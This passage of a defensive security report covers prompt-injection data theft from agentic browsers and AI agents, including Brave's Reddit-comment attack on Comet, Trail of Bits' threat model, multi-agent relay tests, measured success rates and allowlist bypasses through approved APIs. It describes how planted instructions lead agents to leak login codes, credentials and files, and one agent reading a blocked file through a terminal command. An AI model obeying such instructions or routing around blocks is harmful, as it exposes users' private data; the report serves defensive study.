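OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gives August 9, 2026 as the date when ChatGPT Atlas would stop working. OpenAI moved the browser's features to the ChatGPT desktop app and to Chrome. Atlas was the only browser on which Roesner and Kohlbrenner had completed an attack, but their results don't establish whether its replacements are safer.

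**Chrome with Gemini.** Before the tests, Google had announced Agent Origin Sets, which limit the sites an agent can read or act on. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) says the first version tracked only the sites where the agent could act. This may be why Gemini could still read other sites' frames. Google now says that Gemini restricts its activity to websites relevant to the task.

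Google has also given Gemini access to more user data. In July 2026, it connected Chrome to Gemini Spark, an agent that can use the user's logged-in accounts with their permission (Coimbra and Dsilva, 2026, *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome*). In October, Google began rolling out a version of autofill that can take order numbers and flight bookings from Gmail. *Chrome can now pull autofill suggestions straight from Gmail* (Oberoi, 2026) calls the feature a possible "privacy nightmare", though it is for users who have enabled Gemini's personalisation.

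Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested the Claude for Chrome extension in its most permissive mode, "Act without asking". Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* now calls that mode "Skip all approvals", and the newer side panel defaults to a mode that checks each action automatically. Two other changes widen access. The researchers described banking sites as off limits to Claude, but Anthropic now says Claude asks for permission before opening financial sites. The side panel also saves its sessions to the user's history, which the tested version did not seem to do.

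**Firefox.** Mozilla has been testing an optional AI mode for Firefox called Smart Window. It can group open tabs and find pages the user visited earlier, according to Belfiore (2026), in *Firefox : zoom sur les nouveautés de l'assistant IA de Smart Window*. Linuxiac's *Firefox Smart Window Expands in Beta With Built-In AI Assistant* (2026) adds that Smart Window keeps memories on the user's device. These features need some access to tabs and history, which the fixed extract in AI Mode never provided.

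## How hidden instructions join reading and sending into a leak

An agent that can read private pages and send web requests leaks data only when something makes it send out what it has read. Users have little reason to ask for this, but an attacker may want the data and can put instructions in any text the agent reads. Willison's lethal trifecta is an argument about when such instructions can succeed.

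### The lethal trifecta

The trifecta, from June 2025, consists of three conditions:

- The agent has access to private data.
- The agent reads untrusted content, meaning any text or images that an attacker could control.
- The agent can communicate externally in a way that could carry data to the attacker.

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. The attacker leaves an instruction where the agent will read it. The model follows the instruction, collects the private data and sends it out.

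A leak also requires the model to follow the hidden instruction. Models don't behave the same way every time, so any one attempt may fail. But attackers can phrase an instruction in endless ways, and they can often try again. Willison therefore distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

Removing any one of the three conditions blocks the theft, even if the model follows the hidden instruction. An agent without private data has nothing for the attacker to steal. An agent that reads only trusted text won't receive the attacker's instruction. An agent that can't communicate externally may collect the data but can't send it out. The instruction can still do other damage, such as distorting a summary.

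Willison lists 17 products and features in which researchers found such leaks, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to GitLab's Duo chatbot in 2025. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by removing the third condition, a way to send data out. This is probably the easiest condition to remove, because people want these products to work with their private data and with text from others.

A browser can meet all three conditions on a single website, as the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated on Instagram in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026). The researchers sent a user a direct message containing an instruction. When the user asked the agent to summarise the page, the agent collected contact names or parts of other messages. If it could type on the page, it could send these through Instagram's chat.

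### The confused deputy

People were tricking programs into misusing their permissions long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the billing file. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

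Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, its user and its own license, and couldn't specify which one it was using. His remedy was a capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user who had no capability for the billing file couldn't give the compiler one.

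An agentic browser is in much the same position as the compiler. A stranger who can't open the user's mailbox may get the agent to open it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns companies that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions the agent is authorized to take, so they also need to check whom it is acting for.

The comparison is less helpful for finding a remedy. The compiler always used the file name as its user's input, and only lacked a way to pass that information to the operating system. A model can be wrong about whose request it is following, as Ye and colleagues found with their probes. Even with separate capabilities for the mailbox and the web, it may use both on a stranger's behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason. He argues that developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but can only reduce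 the risk from a model.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) tested an agent on seL4, a small operating-system kernel that enforces capabilities, using simulated tasks with planted instructions. When the agent had only the functions that each task needed, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 48% to 7%. The remaining successful attacks used only those functions. In about half of them, the agent had permission to send money because the user wanted to pay a bill, and it paid the attacker.

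Users also sometimes want an agent to follow instructions on a page. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example "follow this recipe", and treats the recipe's instructions as authorized within the scope of that request. An agent that ignored every instruction on a page could not do this task. But a recipe page might also contain an instruction to open the user's email.

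David C recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. For example, an agent that has just read a stranger's comment shouldn't be able to open the user's mailbox, because the stranger can't.

### The attack on Comet

Perplexity's Comet browser had no such rule in July 2025, when researchers at Brave found that a Reddit comment could make it leak a login code. Brave makes a competing browser, but it published a demonstration, and Perplexity acknowledged the flaw. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes the attack from start to finish.

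The comment's text was behind a spoiler tag, which hides it until a reader clicks. The user opened the Reddit post and clicked a button to summarise the page. Comet passed part of the page to the model without distinguishing it from the user's request, and the model followed the instruction in the comment.

After the user clicked the button, the agent got their email address from their Perplexity account page and requested a one-time login code. It read the code in the user's Gmail account, which was already logged in, and replied to the comment with the address and the code. The attacker could then read the reply and take over the Perplexity account. The user didn't have to do anything else.

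The attacker didn't need a website, because both the instruction and the leaked data passed through Reddit. A search for requests to suspicious servers would have found nothing, and the same-origin policy didn't prevent the leak. Deleting sensitive emails beforehand wouldn't have protected the user, because the login code didn't exist until the agent requested it.

Brave reported the flaw on July 25, and Perplexity had a first fix in place two days later. Brave found the fix incomplete the next day. A test on August 13 suggested that the flaw was gone, and Brave published its findings on August 20. Chaikin and Sahib later added that Perplexity still hadn't fully fixed this kind of attack. PPC Land quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying, "This vulnerability is fixed." It also reports that Brave found a new route, through screenshots, two months later.

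Perplexity had already seen similar attacks in an audit of Comet that it hired Trail of Bits to do before launch. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes five attacks that the auditors developed in April 2025. They sent a user's Gmail messages to an outside server when the user asked for a summary of a page. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Brave's attack also relied on Comet's ability to both read private data and send it out, so Perplexity seems to have closed particular routes without removing that combination.

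### Trail of Bits' threat model

Trail of Bits has a more detailed model of such attacks, which divides an agentic browser and its surroundings into four trust zones:

- The chat context includes the conversation and the parts of the agent that run on the user's device.
- Third-party servers run the rest of the agent, usually including the model.
- Browsing origins are the sites that the user visits, each of which is a separate zone with its own private data.
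- The external network is the rest of the internet, including attackers' sites.

Each of the agent's tools moves data between zones. Without adequate controls, these transfers can lead to four kinds of violation, all of which occurred in the Comet attack.

| Violation | Meaning | In the Comet attack |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted data enters the chat context | Comet gives the model the Reddit comment |
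| CTX_IN | Private data from a site enters the chat context | The agent reads the email address and the login code |
| REV_CTX_IN | Data from the chat context changes something on a site | The agent uses the address to request a login code |
| CTX_OUT | Data from the chat context goes out in an external request | The agent posts the address and the code in a reply |

The violations do more damage when combined. With INJECTION alone, the researchers made an agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. Adding CTX_OUT let them leak the conversation, and adding CTX_IN let them leak data from sites where the user was logged in.

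These three violations correspond to the trifecta's conditions, but REV_CTX_IN doesn't, and it allows a leak that the trifecta doesn't cover. In one demonstration, a page got the agent to log the user in to the attacker's account. A user who didn't notice might then enter private information there, without the agent having to read or send any of it.

The researchers tested several browsers but don't name them, because the companies declined to coordinate on disclosure. Readers therefore can't check which products had these flaws or whether the companies have fixed them.

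### Private data without files

An agent with no files, mailbox or logins can still meet the trifecta's first condition, access to private data. Many chatbots remember facts about their users, and their software adds these facts to the model's context in each new session. In the simplest arrangement, which *PersistBench* (2026) describes as common, the software adds all of them. The agent then has private data before it makes any tool calls, and a single page request can leak some of it.

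An instruction can also direct the agent to look through its memory. *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (Schneier, 2025) discusses an attack in which a crafted link made Comet consult its memory and connected services instead of searching the web. Storing each user's memories separately doesn't prevent this kind of leak, because a malicious tool's results can lead an agent to retrieve its own user's memories and pass them to the attacker (*Isolated but Exposed*, 2026).

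Even web search can give an agent private data. Trail of Bits had an agent search for nearby restaurants, and the personalised results revealed the user's city. The private-data condition therefore covers anything private that can enter the model's context, even if a developer wouldn't think of it as user data.

### Tools that are safe apart

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect tools to an agent that lets users combine tools from many developers. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 MCP tools from 1,360 servers. They classified the tools with a language model, checked its answers by hand, and ran the tools to see what they could do.

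The researchers confirmed that 1,062 tools could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. Of these, 472 could only bring in text, 391 could only read private data and 180 could only send data. Just two could do all three, so a reviewer who checked each tool separately would find almost none that met the trifecta's conditions, but a user could meet them by installing one ordinary tool of each kind.

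Zhao and colleagues probably undercount the tools that can send data. They give fetch tools as an example of tools that bring in text, and found only six tools that could both bring in text and send data. But a fetch tool that accepts any address can do both.

No single developer can easily prevent these combinations. *MCP-38* (2026) points out that each tool can comply fully with security policy while the tools together allow a leak. The maker of a file reader doesn't know whether the user has also installed an email tool. Willison thinks users who mix tools can stay safe only by avoiding the full combination.

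Some tools meet all three conditions on their own. GitHub's official MCP server could read private code and public issues, which anyone can write. It could also create pull requests (proposed changes to a project), which could make the private code public.

### Agents that pass notes

Suppose one agent reads web pages but has no private data, while another reads the user's email but never visits the web. Neither meets all three conditions. But if the first agent sends the second a summary, the summary may contain an instruction planted in a web page.

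Alhindi tested this with five agents that handled a fictional company's bills. One read suppliers' emails, while the others could see private records and take actions such as approving payments. The agents passed text to each other in messages and through a shared ledger. No single agent could do all three things: read strangers' text, see private data and make changes.

Alhindi sent the team a genuine-looking invoice and, in an accompanying note, asked any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. In 23 of 40 runs, the note reached the coordinating agent, which never read email itself. In seven of those runs, the coordinator changed the account. The attacker received no money during the tests, because the agents had approved the invoices with the old account details, but the next payment would have gone to the new account.

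Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. The note didn't reach any agent in another 40 runs. He used one small model, one email and a team of agents he had designed, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. But the test confirms that instructions can pass through agents that each seem safe.

A few fixed fields are enough for an invoice, but many tasks depend on what a page means. For these, *L3M* (2026) proposes a separate, temporary agent with no files or network access, which reads the page and answers one question, such as whether it reports a certain type of bug. Ordinary software turns the answer into one of three fixed words, and the main agent sees only that word. The page can convey at most log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits, to the main agent per answer, provided the timing and any failures reveal nothing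 more. This doesn't help if the main agent also reads the page.

### The Agents Rule of Two

One could object that every useful agent meets all three conditions. An email assistant has to read private messages, many of them from strangers, and send replies. OpenClaw, an agent controlled through messaging apps, also has all three abilities by design. *ASTELD* (2026), drawing on a Microsoft security analysis, describes this combination as a property of OpenClaw's architecture rather than an ordinary bug.

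Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) accepts that some tasks need all three, but not that an agent should have them together without supervision. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state, for instance by deleting a file, or communicate externally.

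An agent that needs all three without starting a new session requires supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

Meta gives three ways to apply the rule to an email assistant. The assistant could read email only from trusted senders, but this fails if an attacker takes over a trusted account, as Alhindi's test simulated. It could work without sensitive data, but then it couldn't do much with a real inbox. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. The last option keeps most of the assistant's usefulness but takes some of the user's time.

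Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) calls the rule the best practical advice available, partly because "changing state" covers harmful actions as well as data theft. Meta's diagram originally labelled each pair of properties "safe". In a later addition to the post, Willison objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm even without private data, and Meta revised the diagram. Meta also warns in its guidance that the rule leaves some risks uncovered, including the agent's own mistakes. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) notes that an agent with all three properties can also cause harm while following its task.

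The rule relies on a new session to clear out planted instructions, but long-term memory can carry them into later ones. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes how an instruction saved in Gemini's memory can affect later sessions. A developer who relies on new sessions therefore has to treat memory as untrusted too, or turn it off.

Changing an agent's permissions during a session is also risky, because the model still has everything it has read. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes counting every property an agent has had since the session began, and applying the same count to any agents it creates. Meta's less strict approach would let an agent start with web access, then permanently turn off communication before opening internal systems. This seems to prevent theft, since the agent can't send private data after reading it. But the developer has to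 close every outbound channel, including images in the agent's answer.

Applying the rule to a web agent is harder than it looks, because an unrestricted web tool gives the agent two of the three properties. It brings in text from strangers, and it can send data out through what *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) calls "an ordinary browsing action". Under the rule, the agent then can't have access to private data without supervision.

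Two of Meta's examples get around this. A research assistant can visit any web address, but its browser has no saved logins and it gets little private information beyond the user's request. A travel assistant can use the user's private information, but it can't open web addresses it composed, and the user has to confirm every booking.

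## How reliably models resist hidden instructions while browsing

The simplest safeguard would be a model that never follows a planted instruction. Its user could then give it logins and an unrestricted fetch tool without much worry. Companies have trained models to resist these instructions for several years. The best models now resist nearly every attack in some published tests, but older and smaller ones do much worse.

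An attack success rate means little unless you know which model the testers used, who wrote the attacks and how many times the attacker could try. If an attack fails 99 times and works on the hundredth try, its success rate is 1% when testers count each attempt, but 100% when they count whether any attempt worked.

### What injections on real websites want

Few of the injections on public web pages seem meant to steal data. Khodayari and colleagues found 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages, drawn from Common Crawl and two search engines for internet-connected servers. More than half were meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense. Only 13, fewer than one in a thousand, were meant to steal data. Nine of those targeted the system's standing instructions, and four targeted other secrets.

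The researchers also tested whether such injections work. They took a random sample of 100 distinct injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, giving each model every page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. In six cases, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

Models followed 3.9% of the injections in plain text but 1.1% when they received the page's HTML code, which often shows that a passage is hidden from human readers. Some of this improvement is misleading, because the code was too long for some models to process at all. The smallest models followed 8% of the injections in plain text. Many simple fetch tools strip out the code and return only the text, so they deliver pages in the format where models followed more injections.

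These rates are probably too low for the attacks that matter most, because a search for known phrasings mainly finds injections that bluntly order the model to drop its task. Khodayari and colleagues also couldn't see pages behind a login, such as emails, or injections that a site shows only to AI agents. Malicious injections may also be becoming more common, as they cite a Google analysis that found 32% more of them in Common Crawl in February 2026 than in November 2025.

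### A small model with no protection

*Silent Egress* tests a setup that is close to a worst case. Lan and colleagues built an agent on qwen2.5:7b, a 2024 model small enough to run on a good laptop. They put made-up secrets in its context and always asked it to summarise a page. The harness fetched the page automatically, including its title and description.

The researchers tried 16 versions of the attack, varying where the instruction was on the page, whether the agent reached the page through redirects, and whether the agent was told to send the secret in one request or in four pieces. They ran each version 30 times. The agent sent data to the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%. It never contacted that server in 120 control runs with harmless pages, so the leaks weren't accidents.

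Attacks that sent the whole secret in a single request succeeded in 238 of 240 runs. Splitting the secret across several requests lowered this to 185 of 240, probably because a small model easily loses track of a task with several steps. However, the pieces were harder to spot, because a filter that checks one request at a time gets only a fragment.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they made things easy for the attacker, because the secrets were in plain view and the agent had almost no standing instructions. They didn't test larger models but suggest these could be even more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Most later evidence suggests that larger models are less vulnerable, at least to obvious attacks.

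### The framing gap

A model that resists obvious attacks may still fall for subtler ones. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested this on six models, all about two years old or older when the paper came out. The agent had a fake secret and a rule to keep it confidential, and its tools recorded each request without sending it. In each trial, the agent saw a harmless version of a page and a poisoned one. The paper counted an attack as successful only if the agent kept the secret on the harmless page and leaked it on the poisoned one.

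Rahman and Kim first tested ten kinds of overt instruction to leak a secret. GPT-4o, the strongest of the six models, resisted all of them in 200 trials. They then tried eight other versions, most of which presented the leak as a routine part of the task or made the attacker's server look like a trusted one. GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40% of these trials, and two of the versions worked every time.

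| Model | Overt instructions | Same leak, presented differently |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 28% |

Small changes in wording greatly affected whether an attack worked. When Rahman and Kim reworded one successful attack in five ways, the success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 52%. An attacker who tried three of the five would have about a 96% chance of at least one success. But the 13 new attacks they wrote from scratch failed in all 130 trials. An attacker may therefore struggle to find a first attack that works, but can then vary it with little effort.

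Rahman and Kim removed the confidentiality rule to test whether the disguise had helped the model justify breaking it. The attack's success rate rose only from 32% to 38%, which is within the normal variation between runs, so the rule had made little difference. GPT-4o apparently took the instruction as part of its task and didn't recognise that following it would leak data, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge text by how it sounds.

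ChatGPT, the finished product, did better than the model alone. Rahman and Kim put four of their attacks on public pages and asked ChatGPT to summarise the pages. The secret didn't appear in its replies in any of the 48 trials, but that is too few trials to rule out a true leak rate of up to 7.4%. The researchers checked only the replies for the secret, and they couldn't tell whether a filter, a newer model or something else had stopped the leaks.

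Current models may handle these particular attacks well, but testing with only overt attacks can still miss a model's weaknesses. A developer who had tested GPT-4o that way would have given it a perfect score.

### Warnings to the model and limits on the network

Developers often try to protect an agent by warning it about web pages. Lan and colleagues compared such warnings with limits that the harness enforces, using an attack that always succeeded against an unprotected agent. They tested each defence 30 times.

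| Defence | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Warning in the standing instructions | 67% |
| Labels marking web text as untrusted | 100% |
| Warning and labels | 57% |
| List of approved sites | 0% |
| Block on suspicious addresses | 0% |

The labels alone had no effect, and the agent still leaked data in more than half of the runs that used both the labels and the warning. With the list of approved sites, the agent tried to leak the secret in every run, and the harness blocked every attempt.

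The comparison makes the network limits look somewhat more effective than they are, because the researchers chose an attacker's server that was clearly not on the list of approved sites. A real attacker might find a way to collect data through one of those sites. Lan and colleagues also tested two filters that searched outgoing requests for secrets, and these stopped every leak too. The agent attempted far fewer leaks when the filters were on, which is odd because they checked its requests only after it had written them. The researchers suggest that the model was avoiding the filters, but it's hard to see how it could have known about them.

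A more detailed warning can work better. Rahman and Kim gave GPT-4o a rule that listed forbidden ways to share the secret and ended with a phrase covering all others. The model then leaked nothing in 120 trials. When they removed the final phrase, the attack's success rate rose to 49%.

Training doesn't necessarily solve this either. Rahman and Kim tested SecAlign, a published method that trains a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text, on Llama 3.1 8B. The trained model resisted a standard injection in all 20 trials but leaked the secret in 33% of trials with the disguised attacks. The same model without this training leaked it in 21%, a difference that could be due to chance. SecAlign's developers hadn't trained it for agents with tools, so this test was harder than what it was designed for.

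Rahman and Kim stopped the disguised attacks by dividing the agent into one part that read the page and another that held the secret, with neither having access to both.

### LayerX's test of six agentic browsers

In 2026, LayerX, a company that sells browser security, tested six finished products: ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Anthropic's Claude extension, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. LayerX built a page that got the agent to act as if it were playing a game in which the usual rules didn't apply. A later step in the game sent the agent to the user's private GitHub repository and instructed it to copy out the login credentials stored there.

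*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that all six agents in LayerX's test copied the credentials and sent them to the attacker. None flagged this as a violation of its rules. The credentials were in a harmless file LayerX made for the test, but the same page could have sent the agent to any site where the user was logged in.

LayerX reported that OpenAI had fixed the problem in Atlas, while Perplexity closed the report without acting on it. Anthropic tried to fix its extension, but LayerX found that the patch didn't work. The makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not respond. LayerX recommended that agentic browsers ask the user before reading from logged-in accounts and treat any claim that the usual rules no longer apply as a warning sign.

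A single demonstration doesn't establish how often the attack would work, and LayerX benefits when people worry about browsers. Still, the result is hard to dismiss because the attack worked on all six products. These were real products with whatever safeguards their makers had added, and three came from companies that had been working on prompt injection for some time.

### Rates in system cards

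In a system card, a developer reports its tests of a new model. Anthropic's cards include success rates for injections against browser agents, and these rates have fallen substantially.

In late 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in its Chrome extension against an adaptive attacker, which tries and combines many techniques known to work. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. Its success rate was 8.0% against the model alone and 1.4% with Anthropic's newest safeguards added, such as classifiers that scan for injections. Anthropic still called prompt injection "far from a solved problem".

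*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on a later card, gives the following rates for three newer models. The percentages appear to be out of 148 browser scenarios.

| Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.7% | 0% |

Anthropic probably used stronger attacks or counted successes differently when it tested Opus 4.6, so the results don't show that the model was ten times as easy to fool as Opus 4.5. The difference between models within the table is still large, with attacks succeeding in 119 scenarios against Opus 4.6 and only one against Mythos Preview.

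Claude Opus 5 did as well or better. The attacks failed in all 129 browser scenarios on its card, according to The Decoder. Even if those scenarios were a fair sample of what attackers will try, the true success rate could still be about 2.3%. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.8% against Claude Fable 5, and 5.5% against Opus 4.8, an earlier model.

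Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and described it in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The model's *System Card* (2026) makes a slightly weaker claim, that results were similar or better on every injection test. It also says that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

Resistance to hidden commands also matters in cheaper models, because developers tend to use them for large, repetitive jobs such as reading thousands of pages. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's budget model, is much better at this than its predecessor.

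Anthropic has an interest in good results and designs many of these tests itself. But results on Gray Swan's test also improved from one model to the next, and easier tests probably don't explain the whole trend. The rates may not carry over to attackers who use techniques Anthropic doesn't know.

The rates also don't cover flaws in the software around the model. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could start one of Claude for Chrome's nine built-in tasks by faking a click, because Claude's extension didn't check whether the user had really clicked. Claude's extension could then read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, notes that this happened silently if the user had turned on "Act without asking". Even a model that resisted every hidden instruction wouldn't have prevented it, because the request seemed to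 come from the user.

### How a 1% success rate grows

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, regardless of how the others turn out, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is 0.99ⁿ. The attacker's chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

An attacker can easily make 300 attempts, for instance by sending 300 emails or comments. They can also target many people at once. If 10,000 agents read a poisoned page and each has a 1% chance of leaking data, the attacker can expect about 100 leaks on average, even if the attempts aren't independent.

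Real attempts usually aren't independent. VentureBeat reported that when Opus 4.6 was tested operating a computer through its graphical interface, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached only 78.6%, presumably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. If the attempts had been independent, the attacker would have been almost certain to succeed by the 30th. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

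The formula can also understate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than one who repeats the same attack. It also requires a success rate per attempt. Gray Swan's 2.0% for Opus 5 already covers 15 attempts, which would be about 0.13% per attempt if the attempts were independent.

### The dispute over partial protection

Willison regards a product that stops 95% of attacks as a failure, and the same reasoning applies to one that stops 99%. The remaining 1% can still steal a user's password, and nobody would accept a database that ran 1% of an attacker's commands.

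OpenAI also doubts that models will resist every attack, but it draws a different conclusion. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares prompt injection to social engineering, in which a criminal manipulates a person instead of breaking into a computer. The most effective injections now use plausible stories instead of blunt commands. In 2025, outside researchers reported one such injection, an email that looked like routine office work. It succeeded against ChatGPT in half of the tests in which the user made a particular request.

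OpenAI argues that developers should design agents so that a successful manipulation does little damage. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to get one, and the employer doesn't expect the worker to catch every lie, so it sets a limit on refunds and has software flag suspicious messages.

This is a good argument against relying on the model alone, and it makes partial protection more reasonable. If an injection can only spoil a summary, a 1% success rate may be acceptable. Refusing to use any agent that can be fooled would also rule out a lot of useful work, much as a company would lose useful work if it refused to hire anyone who could be lied to.

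Other companies also combine defences. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft marks untrusted text, strengthens its standing instructions and uses a separate product to detect attacks. If the model follows 1% of injections and a detector misses 10%, one attack in a thousand gets past both.

But that calculation assumes the model and the detector fail independently. An injection disguised as ordinary work may fool both for the same reason. OpenAI reports that filters for incoming text usually miss fully developed attacks, because spotting one can be as hard as spotting a lie. Rahman and Kim's detector did catch all 80 disguised pages they gave it, but they had told it exactly what to look for.

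Anthropic's figures suggest that extra safeguards help much more in some settings than in others. They stopped about 90% of the browser attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.6. In the computer-use test with 200 attempts, they lowered the attack success rate only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

The comparison with employees also has limits. Millions of people use copies of the same model, so an attack that works on one copy will probably work on many others, whereas a trick that fools one worker may not fool the next. A company also can't cap a leak the way it can cap a refund at $50, because leaking even a small part of a password is unsafe. The closest equivalent for private data is to restrict what the agent can read or which servers it can contact.

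## Restricting an agent to a list of approved sites

An allowlist specifies the only sites an agent may contact. If the model tries to open a page on any other site, ordinary software blocks the request. For example, a company might let its support agent open only the company's help pages and those of two suppliers. An attacker may still trick the model into gathering private data, but the agent can't send it to the attacker's server.

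The main benefit of a list of approved sites is control over where data goes. A list also limits which strangers can put text in front of the agent, but less reliably, because many reputable sites publish text that anyone can write.

### Where developers enforce the list

An allowlist is simplest to enforce in the web tool. Developers can give Anthropic's fetch tool a list of allowed domains, which Willison considers much stronger than the tool's standard limits. But a list in one tool doesn't restrict the agent's other tools.

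The user's browser loads the images in a chatbot's answer without going through the harness, so developers can list the approved sites for images in a content security policy.

An agent that writes and runs programs needs another limit, because a program can connect to the internet without using a web tool. Developers can run these programs in an isolated environment, called a sandbox, and send the programs' traffic through a proxy that forwards requests to approved sites and refuses the rest. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine with this kind of proxy.

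These checks compare the host in a request with a list of approved sites. Text on a web page can't change the result, so the checks work even if the model is completely fooled, as they did in the *Silent Egress* tests.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine work, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so the model had little reason to be suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only limits outside the model would have stopped the theft, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of reach.

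Limits on which sites an agent can reach are weaker if the software can make exceptions. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides which commands must run inside it. Anthropic warns that a persuasive injection or a tired user's click can let a command run outside the sandbox. The original version of Cowork had no component that could grant such an exception.

### The hidden premise

An allowlist prevents data theft only if no approved site can pass data to an attacker. The software checks which site receives a request but cannot control what that site does with it.

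In 2025 and early 2026, researchers showed that five products from large or well-known companies leaked private data to an outsider, even though each product allowed requests only to approved sites.

### Approved sites where strangers can collect data

The plainest flaw was in the default allowlist for the browser in Google's coding tool Antigravity. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* showed that the list included a public request-logging service, where anyone can create an address and see the requests that arrive there, including the full addresses. In the leak described earlier, the agent opened an address containing the user's code and passwords, so an attacker could read them without running a server.

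Antigravity also blocked the agent's file reader from opening the file that contained the passwords. The agent printed the file with a terminal command instead, which the block didn't cover.

The obvious fix is to remove the logging service from the list. Google already warned new users about the risk of data theft, so PromptArmor published its findings in November 2025 without first reporting them to Google. Willison noted at the time that Google listed data theft through the browser agent as a known issue it was working to fix.

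The leak from Superhuman's email assistant, described earlier, was possible because its content security policy approved the host that Google Forms shares with Google's documents. According to PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, the policy also didn't stop the assistant's web search feature from opening any address, so an attacker didn't need the form. PromptArmor reported the first flaws on a Friday night in December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on Monday, released its first patch on Tuesday and kept releasing patches until January 11, 2026.

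Claude Cowork's list of approved sites included Anthropic's own API, the service that lets other software use Claude. Cowork can't work without it, but the API also accepts file uploads from any account holder, including an attacker. Two days after Cowork's release in January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could exploit this. A document with hidden instructions gave the agent the key to the attacker's account, and the agent used it to upload one of the user's loan documents there. Cowork never asked for approval. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model, but the more resistant Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records in a separate test.

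Rehberger had found the same flaw three months earlier in Claude's feature for running code. The default setting was called "Package managers only", but the first site on its list was Anthropic's API. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* explains that an attacker could take files of up to 30 megabytes this way. Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as out of scope within an hour, then acknowledged five days later that it should not have.

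Anthropic couldn't remove its API from the list without breaking Cowork, so it added a check on the account. A proxy inside the virtual machine now passes on only API requests that carry the user's session token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. Rehberger had proposed a similar restriction. The check has to run on the user's computer because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's request.

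Anthropic now describes an allowlist as a "capability grant". Approving a site gives the agent access to everything the site can do, including features the developer never considered.

### A domain that lapsed

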